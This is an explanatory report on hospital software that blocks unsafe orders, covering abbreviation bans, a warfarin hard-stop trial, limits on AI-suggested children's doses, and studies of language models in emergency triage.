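Staff may forget or ignore a hospital policy that bans AI-issued discharge orders, but software that blocks the order is harder to ignore. Hospitals have already tried this kind of enforcement. The two cases with the best evidence, a list of forbidden abbreviations and a block on a dangerous drug combination, date from 2001 to 2010 and did not involve AI.

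### Abbreviations that change a dose

The Joint Commission warned hospitals about medical abbreviations in 2001 and created its official "Do Not Use" list in 2004. Joint Commission's *Facts about the Official “Do Not Use” List of Abbreviations* (2015) gives the misreading behind each entry:

| Banned form | Possible misreading | Correct form |
| --- | --- | --- |
| U or u | A zero, a 4 or "cc" | unit |
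| IU | IV (intravenous) or 10 | International Unit |
| QD and QOD | Each other | daily, every other day |
| Trailing zero, as in 1.0 mg | 10 mg | 1 mg |
| No leading zero, as in .5 mg | 5 mg | 0.5 mg |
| MS, MSO4 and MgSO4 | Morphine sulfate for magnesium sulfate, or the reverse | The drug's full name |

A nurse who misses the decimal point in "1.0 mg" gives ten times the intended dose. Misreading U, the abbreviation for units, as a zero can cause the same error. ISMP (2024) gives the example of 4U read as 40, and a heparin order for "5,000U" could be read as 50,000.

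The ban on trailing zeros has an exception for laboratory results, where the zero shows how precise the measurement was. Software that deleted every trailing zero would remove that information from the laboratory record.

Typing orders removes only some of the danger of error-prone abbreviations and dose notations. ISMP marks QD as a problem mainly in handwriting. It does not mark U or the trailing zero this way, and it wants all three kept off computer screens and printed labels. A language model that wrote "5,000U" in a draft order would create the same risk as a physician who wrote it by hand.

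### Surveys, audits and a trial of alerts

Joint Commission surveyors checked whether staff had written a prohibited abbreviation, regardless of whether anyone had misread it. In 2005 they expected at least 90% compliance in handwritten documents and 100% on preprinted forms, according to Relias Media's *JCAHO alters goal about standard abbreviations*. In *Unapproved abbreviations most problematic patient safety goal*, the surveyor Sonja Nisson explained that a hospital had still broken the rule if a pharmacist phoned to ask what "QD" meant, even though the call might have protected the patient.

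Many hospitals failed to comply with the "do not use" list of abbreviations. Nisson put non-compliance at 43.3% in 2005, while *Adding to 'do not use' list requirement is dropped* put it at 27% at about the same time. *Abbreviations* (2008) reported 22% for 2006. The first two figures differ so much that the apparent improvement may not be real, and survey failure rates don't measure how many orders contained a banned abbreviation.

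Habit was a large part of the problem. A manager at Rockingham Memorial Hospital in Virginia said physicians had been writing "QD" for 30 years or more. The hospital had an auditor sample charts and record who had used which abbreviation, and it soon reached its 95% target. The University of Kentucky instead built the ban into its ordering system, and at Stanford compliance improved when nurses started using templates that didn't accept the abbreviations. These are managers' accounts, with no comparison group.

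*A randomized-controlled trial of computerized alerts to reduce unapproved medication abbreviation use* (Myers, Gojraty and colleagues, 2011) tested software enforcement on 59 interns at the University of Pennsylvania. According to Penn Medicine, the interns wrote their daily notes in a computer program that the researchers had set up differently for three groups. One group couldn't save or print a note until they had replaced each banned abbreviation themselves. For another group, the program displayed the correction and made it automatically. The control group saw no alerts.

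The researchers then counted banned abbreviations in the interns' handwritten admission notes, which software could not check. All three groups improved over time, perhaps because the control group picked up better habits from colleagues. Interns who had to make the corrections themselves improved significantly more than either other group. Those whose abbreviations were corrected automatically did no better than those who received no alert, as Myers and colleagues reported in a conference abstract.

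Myers suggested that making the correction by hand helps physicians remember the banned list. But the interns' scores on a test of the list didn't improve in her trial, which counts against this explanation. They may have just got into the habit of writing "daily". The trial was small, and it measured the use of abbreviations, not wrong doses or injured patients.

Automatic correction can still be useful for the document on the screen. *Auto-expansion software prompting reduces abbreviation use in electronic hospital discharge letters* compared letters from before and after a hospital introduced such software. But a physician who relies on it may keep writing "QD" wherever the software isn't running.

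Joint Commission's *Prepublication Standards* (2025) deletes the national list of prohibited abbreviations from the accreditation standards from 1 January 2026, classing it among requirements that the organisation has replaced or moved to guidance. The general duty to use standardised abbreviations and dose designations remains. A ban inside a hospital's ordering system stays in force after such a change until someone removes it. This is fine for the ban on trailing zeros but could be a nuisance when a rule is out of date. Nisson saw the opposite problem with preprinted forms, where old copies resurfaced after hospitals had removed the banned abbreviations.

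### A block on warfarin with an antibiotic

Warfarin prevents blood clots, and patients who take it with the antibiotic trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole are much more likely to bleed. In August 2006, Brian Strom and colleagues began a randomised trial of a block on ordering the two drugs together at two University of Pennsylvania hospitals. Penn Medicine calls it a "nearly hard stop", meaning a clinician could release the order, but only by a deliberately inconvenient method.

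The trial included 1,981 clinicians, nearly all of them resident physicians. For half of them, the system blocked any order that would combine the two drugs and displayed a message that it could not process the order. According to HealthExec's *AIM Feature*, these clinicians could get past the block either by entering that the antibiotic was to prevent Pneumocystis pneumonia, a lung infection that mainly affects people with weakened immune systems, or by phoning the pharmacist. The other clinicians worked under the hospitals' usual system, in which a pharmacist phoned the prescriber about the combination.

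| Response to the alert | With the block | Usual practice |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Did not reorder the drug within 10 minutes | 111 of 194 (57.2%) | 20 of 148 (13.5%) |
| Reordered it within 10 minutes | 83 of 194 (42.8%) | 128 of 148 (86.5%) |

The block halved the share of cases in which the clinician went ahead with the order. The ten-minute limit may make this effect look slightly larger than it was, because some pharmacists probably phoned after the ten minutes had passed and persuaded the prescriber to change the order.

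A less forceful alert had no measurable benefit. In *Randomized clinical trial of a customized electronic alert requiring an affirmative response*, Strom, Schinnar and colleagues (2010) tested a warning that clinicians had to answer before they could continue ordering warfarin with anti-inflammatory painkillers. Clinicians dropped the order after 25% of these warnings, compared with 28% of ordinary warnings that needed no answer. The two trials can't isolate the effect of the block, because they involved different drugs and physicians may have worried less about painkillers. Still, requiring an answer seems to be a poor substitute for blocking the order.

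### Why the trial ended early

The university's ethics board stopped the antibiotic trial in February 2007, about a month before its planned end, because the block had delayed treatment for four patients, two waiting for the antibiotic and two for warfarin. The delays lasted up to three days, according to International Business Times' *Automatic drug safety system can delay treatment*, though Penn Medicine says none of the four came to harm. David Bates of Brigham and Women's Hospital wrote in an editorial that the antibiotic is the best drug for some serious infections, and that going without it was more dangerous for these patients than the interaction.

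Strom thought the prescribers had probably become distracted and never phoned the pharmacist. After the system refused the order, the patient's treatment depended on a busy resident remembering to call. The on-screen exception covered only the prevention of Pneumocystis pneumonia, so a physician treating an active case, where the drug is more urgent, also had to phone.

The trial's main measure couldn't detect any of this. It counted an alert as successful if the clinician didn't reorder the drug, whether the alert had prevented a mistake or nobody had remembered to reorder a drug the patient needed. Separate monitoring of patients found the delays. The ethics board had insisted on that monitoring because it thought the block was so obviously beneficial that withholding it from the control group might be unethical.

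If clinicians with the block had behaved like the control group, they would have reordered the drug about 85 more times. That is about one delayed patient for every 21 combinations the block prevented. These figures don't show whether preventing the combinations was worth the delays, because the trial didn't measure how many of the 85 would have led to a bleed.

AHRQ PSNet's *Unintended effects of a computerized physician order entry nearly hard-stop alert* (2016) notes that the hospitals abandoned the block and kept the pharmacists' calls. Even with the calls, about 300 patients a year received both drugs, some of them for good reason. Strom would save hard stops for cases with no acceptable exception, such as prescribing the acne drug isotretinoin, which causes birth defects, to a pregnant woman. That case justifies a categorical prohibition, but warfarin with the antibiotic needed a conditional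 one that could be lifted as quickly as the patient's illness required.

Later reviews are more favourable to hard stops, but their evidence on safety has gaps. TechTarget's *Hard Stops in EHRs, Clinical Decision Support Can Improve Care* summarises a Yale review of 32 articles. Hard stops did better than softer alerts in three of the four studies that compared them, but none of the four compared how often patients were harmed. *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes* (Bell, Khimji and colleagues, 2025) found that 58 of 69 studies reported that alerts improved prescribing, but only 10 reported patient outcomes.

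The Yale review also found staff working around the blocks. When one hospital required clinicians to record the purpose of chemotherapy in a note template, some avoided the template. In another study, researchers suspected that users were entering false data to stay below the threshold that triggered the stop. A hospital may therefore see few alerts even though its staff are still doing what the block was meant to prevent.

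### Blocking an AI function by drug, age, ward or user

Blocking an AI tool should usually be safer than blocking a drug. If the software withholds a suggested heparin dose, the physician can still work out the dose and order it. This holds only if the physician knows how to calculate the dose and can reach the manual route as quickly as before.

The block should therefore act before the AI produces anything. If the AI drafts the heparin order and the software rejects it when the physician tries to sign, the patient is left waiting for someone to notice that the order never went through, as the four patients in Philadelphia were. An early block also keeps a forbidden suggestion from influencing the physician.

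A record system already holds the information needed for most such rules:

| Block by | Example of a rule | What could go wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Drug | No AI-suggested doses of chemotherapy | Someone types the drug's name as free text, and the software doesn't recognise it |
| Age | No AI-suggested doses for patients under 18 | The birth date is missing or wrong |
| Ward | No AI-drafted orders in intensive care | A patient waits in the emergency department for an intensive care bed, and the record shows the old location |
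| User | No access for staff without training | A temporary physician borrows a colleague's login |

If the drug, age or location is missing, the AI function should stay off, since the physician can do the task without it. A hospital can also combine conditions, for example by allowing AI-suggested antibiotic doses only for adults on general wards.

Documented examples of hospitals blocking AI in this way are hard to find. Utah's prescribing pilot excludes some drugs from AI renewal, but it is a state scheme. Most published experience concerns ordinary orders rather than AI. In *Implementation of mandatory opioid prescribing limits in North Carolina*, administrators described building a state law's limits on opioid prescriptions into their record systems. One said the alerts meant prescribers "cannot prescribe for more than that". Other systems filled in a supply of three, five or seven days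 by default, or prompted the prescriber to confirm compliance with a yes or no.

The North Carolina study uses "hard stop" for any alert that a prescriber must answer before continuing, while the Yale researchers reserve the term for alerts that actually block the prescriber. The difference matters to a hospital buying software because an alert that only requires an answer resembles the compulsory click that failed in Strom's painkiller trial. The hospital should ask the vendor to show what happens when a physician tries to continue past the alert.

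The process for releasing a conditional prohibition should be designed as carefully as the block itself. The screen should list common, justified exceptions so that the physician can select a reason and continue. Rarer exceptions can go to a pharmacist or specialist, if one is available at night. The refused request should stay on the physician's task list until a person approves, replaces or cancels it, so that an interruption doesn't end the patient's treatment. No one on the ward can release an AI function under a categorical prohibition, so the screen should lead straight to the manual order form.

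Each block also needs an owner, such as the chief pharmacist for rules about drugs. The owner decides who can grant exceptions, updates the rule when the hospital adds a drug or opens a ward, and can switch the block off. Without an owner, a block that starts delaying care could run for weeks while the pharmacy and the software team each wait for the other to act.

Before switching a block on, the hospital could run it silently for a few weeks, logging what it would have stopped without stopping anything. Pharmacists could then check those cases for justified exceptions that the designers had missed. Problems will still appear once the block is on. *System-Wide, Electronic Health Record–Based Medication Alerts for Appropriate Prescribing* reports a 2022–2023 pilot of alerts about newer anticoagulants, in which 16 of 243 alerts were false because of incomplete data. Staff also found and fixed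 two faults in the alerts' design or operation.

Once the block is live, the owner should count releases and measure how long patients wait for treatment after the software blocks a request. The owner should also closely read a sample of the requests that nobody pursued, because the four delayed patients in Philadelphia would have been in that group. The owner also has to ask staff what they do when the software blocks a request, because some may turn to a chatbot on a personal phone.

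## AI-suggested doses for children

A record system that can switch off an AI function by patient age can prevent any use of language models for children's doses. These doses carry risks that most adult doses don't. An adult usually gets a standard amount of a common drug, but someone has to calculate a child's dose from weight or, for chemotherapy and some other drugs, body surface area. The right dose per kilogram also changes with age, because a newborn's liver and kidneys clear many drugs slowly and take months to mature.

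Few medicines are made for children, so staff often have to dilute or divide adult ones, according to *Global Prevalence and Associated Factors of Medication Errors in Hospitalized Pediatric Patients*. Physicians also prescribe many drugs to children off-label (outside the uses regulators have approved), often with little evidence about the dose. In Clinical Services Journal's *RCPCH/NPPG publish a new guideline on medicine safety*, Dan Hawcutt of the Royal College of Paediatrics and Child Health (RCPCH) in Britain adds that liquid medicines come in various strengths and that patients range from premature infants to adult-sized teenagers. RCPCH's *Optimising electronic prescribing and medicine administration (EPMA) systems* (2026) cites an estimate that medication errors are three times more likely to harm children than adults, but the figure dates from 2001.

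### A worked dose of morphine

Suppose a two-year-old who weighs 12 kg needs morphine after surgery, and the drug reference gives 0.1 mg per kilogram. The correct dose is 12 × 0.1 = 1.2 mg. A misplaced decimal point or a weight in the wrong unit would change it:

| Mistake | Dose ordered | Source document that exposes it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Decimal point one place too far right | 12 mg | Drug reference: 12 mg ÷ 12 kg is 1 mg/kg, ten times the listed dose |
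| Decimal point one place too far left | 0.12 mg | Drug reference: 0.12 mg ÷ 12 kg is 0.01 mg/kg, a tenth of the listed dose |
| 26.5 pounds recorded as 26.5 kg | 2.65 mg | The measured weight, with its unit |

The 12 mg dose could stop the child's breathing, and 0.12 mg would leave the child in pain. If the morphine comes in 1 mL ampoules of 10 mg, the correct dose is 0.12 mL and the tenfold overdose is 1.2 mL, and both look small in a syringe. The child's overdose takes only two ampoules, whereas the same mistake for a 70 kg adult would mean 70 mg, and a nurse who had to open seven ampoules would probably stop and ask.

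The weight error is harder to catch by recalculating the dose. A pharmacist who divides 2.65 mg by the recorded 26.5 kg gets 0.1 mg/kg, the recommended dose in the drug reference. Comparing the weight with the birth date can raise suspicion, since 26.5 kg is typical of a child of about eight, but someone has to check the scale reading to be sure.

Mistaking pounds for kilograms is easier to overlook when a dose is based on body surface area, because the resulting error is smaller. One common formula multiplies height in centimetres by weight in kilograms, divides by 3,600 and takes the square root. For a child 86 cm tall, the mistake raises the result from 0.54 to 0.80 square metres. The dose is then about 50% too high, compared with 120% for a dose based on weight, but chemotherapy leaves little margin for error.

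A language model that takes the wrong weight from a chart can calculate correctly and still suggest a wrong dose, such as 2.65 mg. *A medically grounded LLM agent–based tool to detect patient safety events* describes software that checks children's emergency charts for wrong adrenaline doses. The software failed to extract a correct age, weight or dose from 14 of 300 charts, and 13 of those 14 contained conflicting or ambiguous information.

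### How language models score on children's doses

Early tests were mostly arithmetic. In *Can large language models assist with pediatric dosing accuracy?*, Levin, Orkaby and colleagues (2025) gave nine calculations to 101 nurses and three models in mid-2024. One was how many millilitres of ibuprofen syrup, at 100 mg per 5 mL, contain 300 mg (15 mL). ChatGPT-4o and Claude got all nine right, Llama 3 8B got six, and the nurses averaged 93%. Those models are now outdated, and the test didn't cover choosing a dose, because the questions supplied it.

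Three newer studies required more judgement. In *User Beware*, Hambrick, Dubinsky and colleagues (2026) asked chatbots for antibiotic doses for patients with acute kidney injury. In *Evaluating the Performance of AI Large Language Models*, Abu-Farha, Abuzaid and colleagues (2025) had models look for errors in children's prescriptions. In *Human-supervised, large language model-based clinical decision support aligned to national newborn protocols*, Kuria, Kamau and colleagues (2026) evaluated a tool called AIFYA in Kenyan newborn units.

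| Study | Models | Cases | Result | Reference or calculator supplied |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hambrick and colleagues | Six chatbots, mostly free versions, 2025 | Three patients, two of them children | 28% to 94% agreement with published doses | None, though some chatbots cited literature |
| Abu-Farha and colleagues | GPT-5, GPT-4o, Copilot and Gemini 2.5 Flash | 60 invented cases, half with an error | 77% to 87% judged correctly in English | None |
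| Kuria and colleagues | A fine-tuned model based on GPT-4 | 40 complex dosing and fluid scenarios | 75% correct, 15% partly correct, 10% incorrect | National protocols and dose calculators |

The two children in Hambrick's study were on machines that continuously filter the blood and also remove some of the antibiotic. OpenEvidence, a chatbot built on medical literature, agreed with published doses most often, and Gemini least often. Answers also changed when the same person asked the same question three times. The highest daily dose averaged nearly six times the lowest for ChatGPT and 1.5 times the lowest for OpenEvidence.

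Matching published doses is a strict test here, because experts often accept a range. Claude matched the researchers' reading of the literature 69% of the time but Lexicomp, a widely used drug reference, only 28% of the time. Still, a sixfold spread is much too wide to be explained by differences in expert opinion.

One of Claude's answers gave a daily dose that was too low and an hourly rate that was too high. For a toddler weighing 10 kg, it recommended 320 to 400 mg of meropenem a day, when the literature supports 800 to 1,200 mg. It then converted its own figure to 13 to 17 mg per kilogram per hour, ten times the correct result. A nurse who set the pump by the daily total would undertreat the infection, while one who used the hourly rate would give roughly three to four times the published dose. The equations made the answer look rigorous, and a reader would have had to redo the conversion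 to find the second error.

The models in Abu-Farha's study found most of the planted errors but raised many false alarms. GPT-5 caught 27 of 30 errors but wrongly flagged 8 of 30 correct prescriptions. If one prescription in ten contained an error, instead of one in two, those rates would produce 9 real alerts and 24 false ones for every 100 prescriptions. In a repeat test two weeks later, Copilot gave the same answers in 90% of cases and Gemini in 70%. The cases were easier than real ones, since each had complete information and at most one error.

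Kuria's study came closest to measuring severity. Its reviewers rated the recommendations in 4 of the 40 dosing scenarios "incorrect", meaning that they were potentially unsafe or contradicted the guidelines. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 24%. Most disagreements concerned weight-based adjustments for extremely premature infants, and the team later refined the dosing software. The tool cited the right protocol page for 96% of its recommendations overall, but only 75% of those recommendations were fully correct. A reviewer therefore needs to check the recommendation itself as well as the link.

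A model can also fail by not giving the dose as a number. *AI Morbidity and Mortality* (2026) gives an example in which Claude Opus 4.7 was asked about a 17 kg boy with an ear infection and recommended amoxicillin "at standard dosing". The expected answer was 80 to 90 mg per kilogram a day, which is 1,360 to 1,530 mg a day for him. Paediatricians often use "standard dose" to mean about half that amount, so a physician who followed the advice could undertreat him.

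The newest models probably make fewer calculation errors, although the best recent evidence comes from radiotherapy. *MedPhysBench* (Nusrat, 2026) tested 12 models on radiation-dose problems, and the best four answered 99.3% to 100% correctly. Others made systematic mistakes. Claude Sonnet 5.5, for example, left out a correction for distance in 19 of 20 problems of one type. When Nusrat planted that omission in 20 worksheets, three weaker models each accepted 16 to 18 of them, even though one of those models usually applied the correction in its own calculations. A good score on calculation therefore doesn't guarantee that a model will notice someone else's mistake, so a hospital that wants a model to check doses has to test it on checking.

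### The pharmacist's check, with and without a model

Before the pharmacy releases the child's morphine, a pharmacist should confirm the weight, divide the dose by it, compare the result with a drug reference and convert the dose into a volume of the product in stock. *Prescribing Errors and Pharmacist Interventions in Paediatric Primary Health Care* describes how pharmacists in Saudi clinics caught children's dosing errors in much the same way, by recalculating from the child's weight and consulting references such as the British National Formulary for Children (BNFC).

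This routine also works for AI-suggested doses, as long as the pharmacist starts from the child's weight and the reference rather than the AI's explanation. *From “assistant” to “autonomous”* presents a hypothetical case in which a model recommends an adult-style fixed dose of gentamicin, an antibiotic that can damage hearing and the kidneys, for a 7 kg infant. The model cites a paediatric dosing table that doesn't exist, and a hurried clinician approves the order. Looking up gentamicin in a real reference would have exposed the overdose, even if no one had searched for the invented table.

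Studies of pharmacists working with a language model have mixed results on dosing. In *Large language model as clinical decision support system augments medication safety*, Ong, Jin and colleagues (2025) created 40 complex cases containing 91 prescribing errors and divided them among six pharmacists in Singapore. The pharmacists identified 46% of the errors on their own and 61% with suggestions from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The differences were not statistically significant in the study's test (p = 0.38), although later work has cited the result as a significant improvement.

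The pharmacists' accuracy on inappropriate dosing fell from 52% to 43% when they had the model's help. Ong and colleagues suggest this happened because the model was trained on general text instead of curated, current dosing guidelines. But giving the model the hospital's own drug guidelines had not helped in an earlier stage of the study, so the lack of guidelines may not fully explain the drop. The youngest patient was 17, so the study is weak evidence about children.

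A Shanghai hospital had better results with a smaller model that ran on its own computers. In *Locally Deployed Large Language Models for AI-Assisted Outpatient Prescription Review* (Liu, Ding and colleagues, 2026), two junior pharmacists reviewed 213 prescriptions with and without the model's alerts. They caught 5 of 11 dosing errors unaided and all 11 with the alerts. Their overall accuracy rose from 82.6% to 97.2%, and their average review time fell from 2.33 minutes to 1.12.

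The software looked up each drug by its code and inserted the official package text into the prompt. This cut the share of prescriptions about which the model made a false statement from 19.7% to 4.7%. Without the package text, nearly half of the false statements were wrong dosing advice. The pharmacists dismissed 10 of the model's 15 false alarms but accepted the other five.

Only 12 of those prescriptions were for children. The data included age but not weight, so the model couldn't have divided the morphine dose by 12 kg. A children's hospital would need to add each child's weight and the date it was measured, then repeat the test with paediatric prescriptions and more experienced pharmacists.

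### Dosing software that doesn't invent a dose

Hospitals have older alternatives to asking a language model for a dose. Validated dosing software multiplies the recorded weight by a dose per kilogram that experts have approved, applies a maximum and returns the same answer every time. Another kind of AI suggests no dose at all. It compares each order with past orders and flags the unusual ones. The three would handle the morphine errors differently:

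| Tool | An order for 12 mg in a 12 kg child | 26.5 pounds entered as 26.5 kg |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Language model | May catch the error, or suggest the same dose | May question the weight, or calculate 2.65 mg |
| Validated dosing software | Blocks or flags a dose above the stored limit | Returns 2.65 mg unless it also compares weight with age |
| AI that flags unusual orders | Probably flags it | May flag it, because the weight is unusual at that age |

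*Effect of a Mobile App on Medication Errors* reports a randomised trial of an app for preparing drugs during simulated resuscitations of children. Staff gave 94 of 260 doses (36.2%) with an error of more than 10% when using conventional methods, compared with 41 of 265 (15.5%) when using the app. Errors remained partly because someone still has to prepare the drug correctly, and 21.2% of preparations in the app group were wrong.

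Many units don't have such software. In an Italian survey, *Medical error in neonatal units*, physicians in 75% of units calculated doses by hand or with an ordinary calculator, and 21% of units reported having dedicated dosing software. Of all units, 36% said they didn't double-check prescriptions. In Britain, the Royal College of Paediatrics and Child Health says that electronic prescribing systems vary widely and don't meet children's needs, particularly for weight-based doses. The college and a paediatric pharmacy group want every system to use the British National Formulary for Children to calculate doses and set safety limits, according to The Pharmaceutical Journal's *National formulary should be integrated into electronic prescribing, paediatric bodies say*.

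Stored rules also need checking. At the Children's Hospital of Fudan University in Shanghai, Li and colleagues built a database for screening children's prescriptions, and at least two senior pharmacists verified the information. This takes a lot of work, but the pharmacists do it before any child needs the drug. Someone has to verify each new answer from a language model while the patient waits.

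*Detection of overdose and underdose prescriptions* (Nagata, Tsuji and colleagues, 2021) describes software that flags unusual orders, using a separate model for each of 21 drugs trained only on age, weight and dose. This approach needs no stored dosing rule, but it depends on past practice, so a dose that a hospital has always got wrong will look normal, and an unusual but correct dose may trigger an alert. *Better medicine through machine learning* reports a study of MedAware, a commercial system, in which chart reviewers found three-quarters of the alerts valid and three-quarters of the valid ones useful, which means slightly more than half of all alerts were useful.

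*When Silence Signals Safety* warns that pharmacists may take the lack of an alert from such systems as confirmation that an order is correct. If the software also moves unflagged orders down the pharmacist's queue, an error it misses may get less human attention than it would without the software.

### Whether to ban AI-suggested doses

The case for an outright ban depends partly on how hard the errors are to spot. A wrong dose for a small child can look like a normal amount of liquid, and a model can give convincing equations or citations to support it. The model may also give a different dose if asked again. Checking the dose properly takes about as long as working it out. Where validated software can calculate the dose more reliably, clinicians lose almost nothing if they are barred from asking a language model.

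Therapeutic Research Center's *Keeping Pediatric Patients Safe* provides a precedent for treating children's drugs more strictly. It advises hospitals to prevent software from automatically verifying high-risk drugs, such as insulin and opioids, for children. This prohibition is conditional because a pharmacist can still approve the order.

People also make serious dosing errors, which is the main argument against a ban. Tenfold errors in weight-based dosing, which Hawcutt says put the risks to children "in sharp focus", were a problem before language models existed. One Australian neonatal unit recorded 583 medication errors of all kinds in 12 years, according to *Voluntary Neonatal Medication Incident Reporting*. Staff rated 98% of the outcomes minor or insignificant, but one error may have contributed to a baby's death. The count is probably low because it includes only errors that staff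 noticed and chose to report. In a unit where physicians calculate doses by hand and no colleague checks the result, banning AI could remove the only second check available.

But that argument supports using AI to check doses, not to suggest them. The pharmacists in Shanghai caught more errors because the model reviewed prescriptions that physicians had already written. A hospital can keep this benefit while forbidding a language model to propose a child's dose. The physician or the dosing software would produce the dose, and the pharmacist would record an assessment before seeing the model's. The model could prompt a second look but could not approve an order, and a nurse would still check the drug at the bedside.

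The ban is harder to defend when there is no validated dose, as for the toddler on a blood-filtering machine whom Hambrick and colleagues describe. Physicians may be most tempted to ask a chatbot in such cases, but its answers are also least dependable then. Hambrick and colleagues see value in using the models to find literature. A hospital could allow that and leave dosing to a specialist pharmacist and a kidney physician, who can measure the drug in the child's blood and adjust the dose.

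A ban on AI-suggested doses for everyone under 18 would cover a 17-year-old who weighs 70 kg and takes an ordinary adult dose, so it might be better to ban AI suggestions for any dose that depends on weight or body surface area. The hospital should set a date to review the ban, since most of the evidence against using language models for this purpose comes from versions released in 2025 or earlier.

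### What children's hospitals do in practice

Stanford Medicine Children's Health in California limits its language model mainly by controlling who uses it and for what. Its internal chatbot, which runs on OpenAI models, is available primarily to nonclinical staff. They had used it about 350,000 times when Arnett reported on it, most often to edit or condense text. Keith Morse, a paediatrician and the hospital's chief medical informatics officer, wants staff to gain experience with administrative tasks before the hospital discusses using language models to detect sepsis or direct care.

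This keeps the internal chatbot out of most dosing decisions without a rule that mentions doses. But Stanford's physicians have a separate tool from the university, and Arnett describes no ban on asking it about a child's dose. The hospital has also piloted AI-drafted replies to patients' messages, and paediatric clinicians used the drafts for about 13% of messages. A parent's message may well ask how much of a medicine to give, so a hospital that bans AI-suggested doses needs to apply the ban to these drafts too.

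Clinicians make up about a third of the users of Boston Children's Hospital's internal chatbot. It can search the hospital's documents and link to the originals, so a physician could use it to find a dosing guideline and read the dose there. Fudan's children's hospital has gone further and uses the Chinese language model DeepSeek to support clinical decisions. *Promoting Responsible DeepSeek Deployment in Health Care* found that the hospital monitors the model under its own evaluation framework but has published no details, so other hospitals can't tell whether that monitoring would catch a tenfold dosing error.

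## Emergency triage and decisions with no time to check

A pharmacist can check a child's dose by looking up the drug and redoing the calculation, but a triage nurse can't look up how urgent a particular patient is. The nurse also has only three to five minutes per patient, according to *Perceptions and attitudes of emergency department nurses toward artificial intelligence applications*, to cover the complaint, vital signs and medical history. In the Sydney children's hospital, a second nurse's check of a single drug took longer than that.

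Many US hospitals use the Emergency Severity Index (ESI), which runs from level 1, for patients who need life-saving treatment at once, down to level 5. The nurse chooses a level based on how urgent the case looks and how many resources, such as blood tests and scans, the patient will probably need. The Manchester Triage System, used in Europe, has five colours from red to blue (Boğa, 2026, *Impact of Artificial Intelligence-supported Triage Systems on Emergency Department Management*).

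Over-triage, the opposite of under-triage, gives a bed or a physician's attention to someone who could have waited, which delays other patients. Nurses often make both errors. ACEP Now's *Data-Driven Approach Yields New Approach for Emergency Department Triage* cites a study of 5.3 million visits to 21 hospitals in which about one in three patients got the wrong triage level. The article also notes that 50% to 70% of patients are assigned to level 3, where the course of the illness is uncertain and waits are long.

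### Mount Sinai's test of ChatGPT Health

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, which gives health guidance to the public, on 7 January 2026. Researchers at Mount Sinai in New York began testing it two days later. For *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026), they wrote 30 medical scenarios, each in two versions, one with only symptoms and history and one that added findings such as vital signs and laboratory results. They ran each of the 60 cases 16 times, varying the patient's race and sex, whether the patient faced an obstacle such as poor insurance, and whether the patient quoted someone else's opinion of the symptoms.

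ChatGPT Health had to choose one of four levels: monitor at home, see a doctor within weeks, see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours, or go to the emergency department now. Three physicians had set the correct levels using clinical guidelines. In clear emergencies, ChatGPT Health chose the 24-to-48-hour option in 33 of 64 answers (51.6%). It also recommended seeing a doctor for 64.8% of patients who could have stayed at home, but sent none of them to an emergency department.

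Those 64 emergency answers cover only two illnesses. One patient had asthma and was still wheezing after using his inhaler four times, and the other had diabetic ketoacidosis. Asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 misses. One answer described the patient's raised carbon dioxide as an early sign that his breathing was failing, then played it down because he could still speak in full sentences. In a separate set of 128 answers about stroke, anaphylaxis, meningitis and a tear in the aorta, the product missed nothing. The failures came in cases where the danger lay in how the illness was likely to develop, so they don't show that the product misses half of all emergencies.

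Ramaswamy and colleagues also examined borderline cases, in which either of two neighbouring urgency levels was acceptable. The rating shifted in 13.3% of answers (32 of 240) when the patient quoted a friend or relative, compared with 3.3% (8 of 240) otherwise. In the abstract, they attribute this to friends and family who played down the symptoms, but according to the methods section, some of the quoted remarks raised a false alarm. Of the 40 shifts, 21 were towards less urgent care, and 30 of the 32 that followed a remark stayed within the range the physicians accepted. A friend's or relative's opinion can sway the rating, but it rarely produced an unsafe one here and had no significant effect in the clear cases.

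Irrelevant facts also stopped ChatGPT Health from showing a banner with a crisis line for people at risk of suicide. For a man who had thought about taking a lot of pills, the banner appeared in all 16 answers when the prompt gave only his symptoms, and in none of the 16 when it also included normal blood test results.

### Replies and retests

OpenAI has said that the product "isn't intended for diagnosis or treatment", Healthcare Brew (2026) reported, but this doesn't help a user who asks anyway. A spokesperson also replied that the study didn't reflect typical use, according to *ChatGPT Health Under-Triaged 52% of Emergencies*, by the medical AI company iatroX. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) gives that objection some support. It tested the same cases on six other models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude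 Opus 4.6, and varied the wording of the question and the form of the answer.

Another team ran the full Mount Sinai test on OpenEvidence, the chatbot for physicians that did best on children's antibiotic doses. Jia, Omar and colleagues (2026), in *OpenEvidence errs on the safe side in a structured test*, found far fewer missed emergencies and no effect from friends' remarks. The results for the asthma and ketoacidosis cases are:

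| What the researchers tested | Emergencies under-triaged |
| --- | --- |
| ChatGPT Health, original test | 51.6% |
| Six other models, original prompt | 16.7% |
| Six other models, patient's wording, free-text answer | 50.0% |
| Six other models, patient's wording, one-letter answer | 20.8% |
| OpenEvidence, original test | 12.5% |

When the six models answered in free text, every answer that counted as under-triage told the patient to be seen the same day. Many added a condition, such as going straight to the emergency department if a blood sugar reading was high. The four-level scale has no category for that advice, so the two models that graded the answers put it in the 24-to-48-hour category. Because the models gave new answers in each format, Fraile Navarro and colleagues can't say how much of the difference between formats came from the advice and how much from the scoring.

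They also point out that ChatGPT Health missed only one of the four emergency cases when each was presented in its basic version, with no quoted remark and no obstacle to care. That comparison makes the product look better than it was. When the asthma case included only symptoms, ChatGPT Health sent the patient to the emergency department in just one of 16 versions, which happened to be the basic one. A stronger objection is that the clinician who audited the retest disagreed that the asthma patient had to go to an emergency department immediately. If that clinician is right, most of the original misses should not have been counted as misses.

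Results from real patient records are less reassuring. *Beyond Acuity Accuracy* (2026) compared two patient-facing triage systems on 10,030 emergency visits, 1,185 of them at level 1. The better system under-triaged 67.1% of level 1 patients, nearly always to level 2, which still means prompt care. The other assigned 45.1% of level 1 patients to level 3 or a less urgent level. The better system's caution also led it to over-triage 65.6% of level 3 patients.

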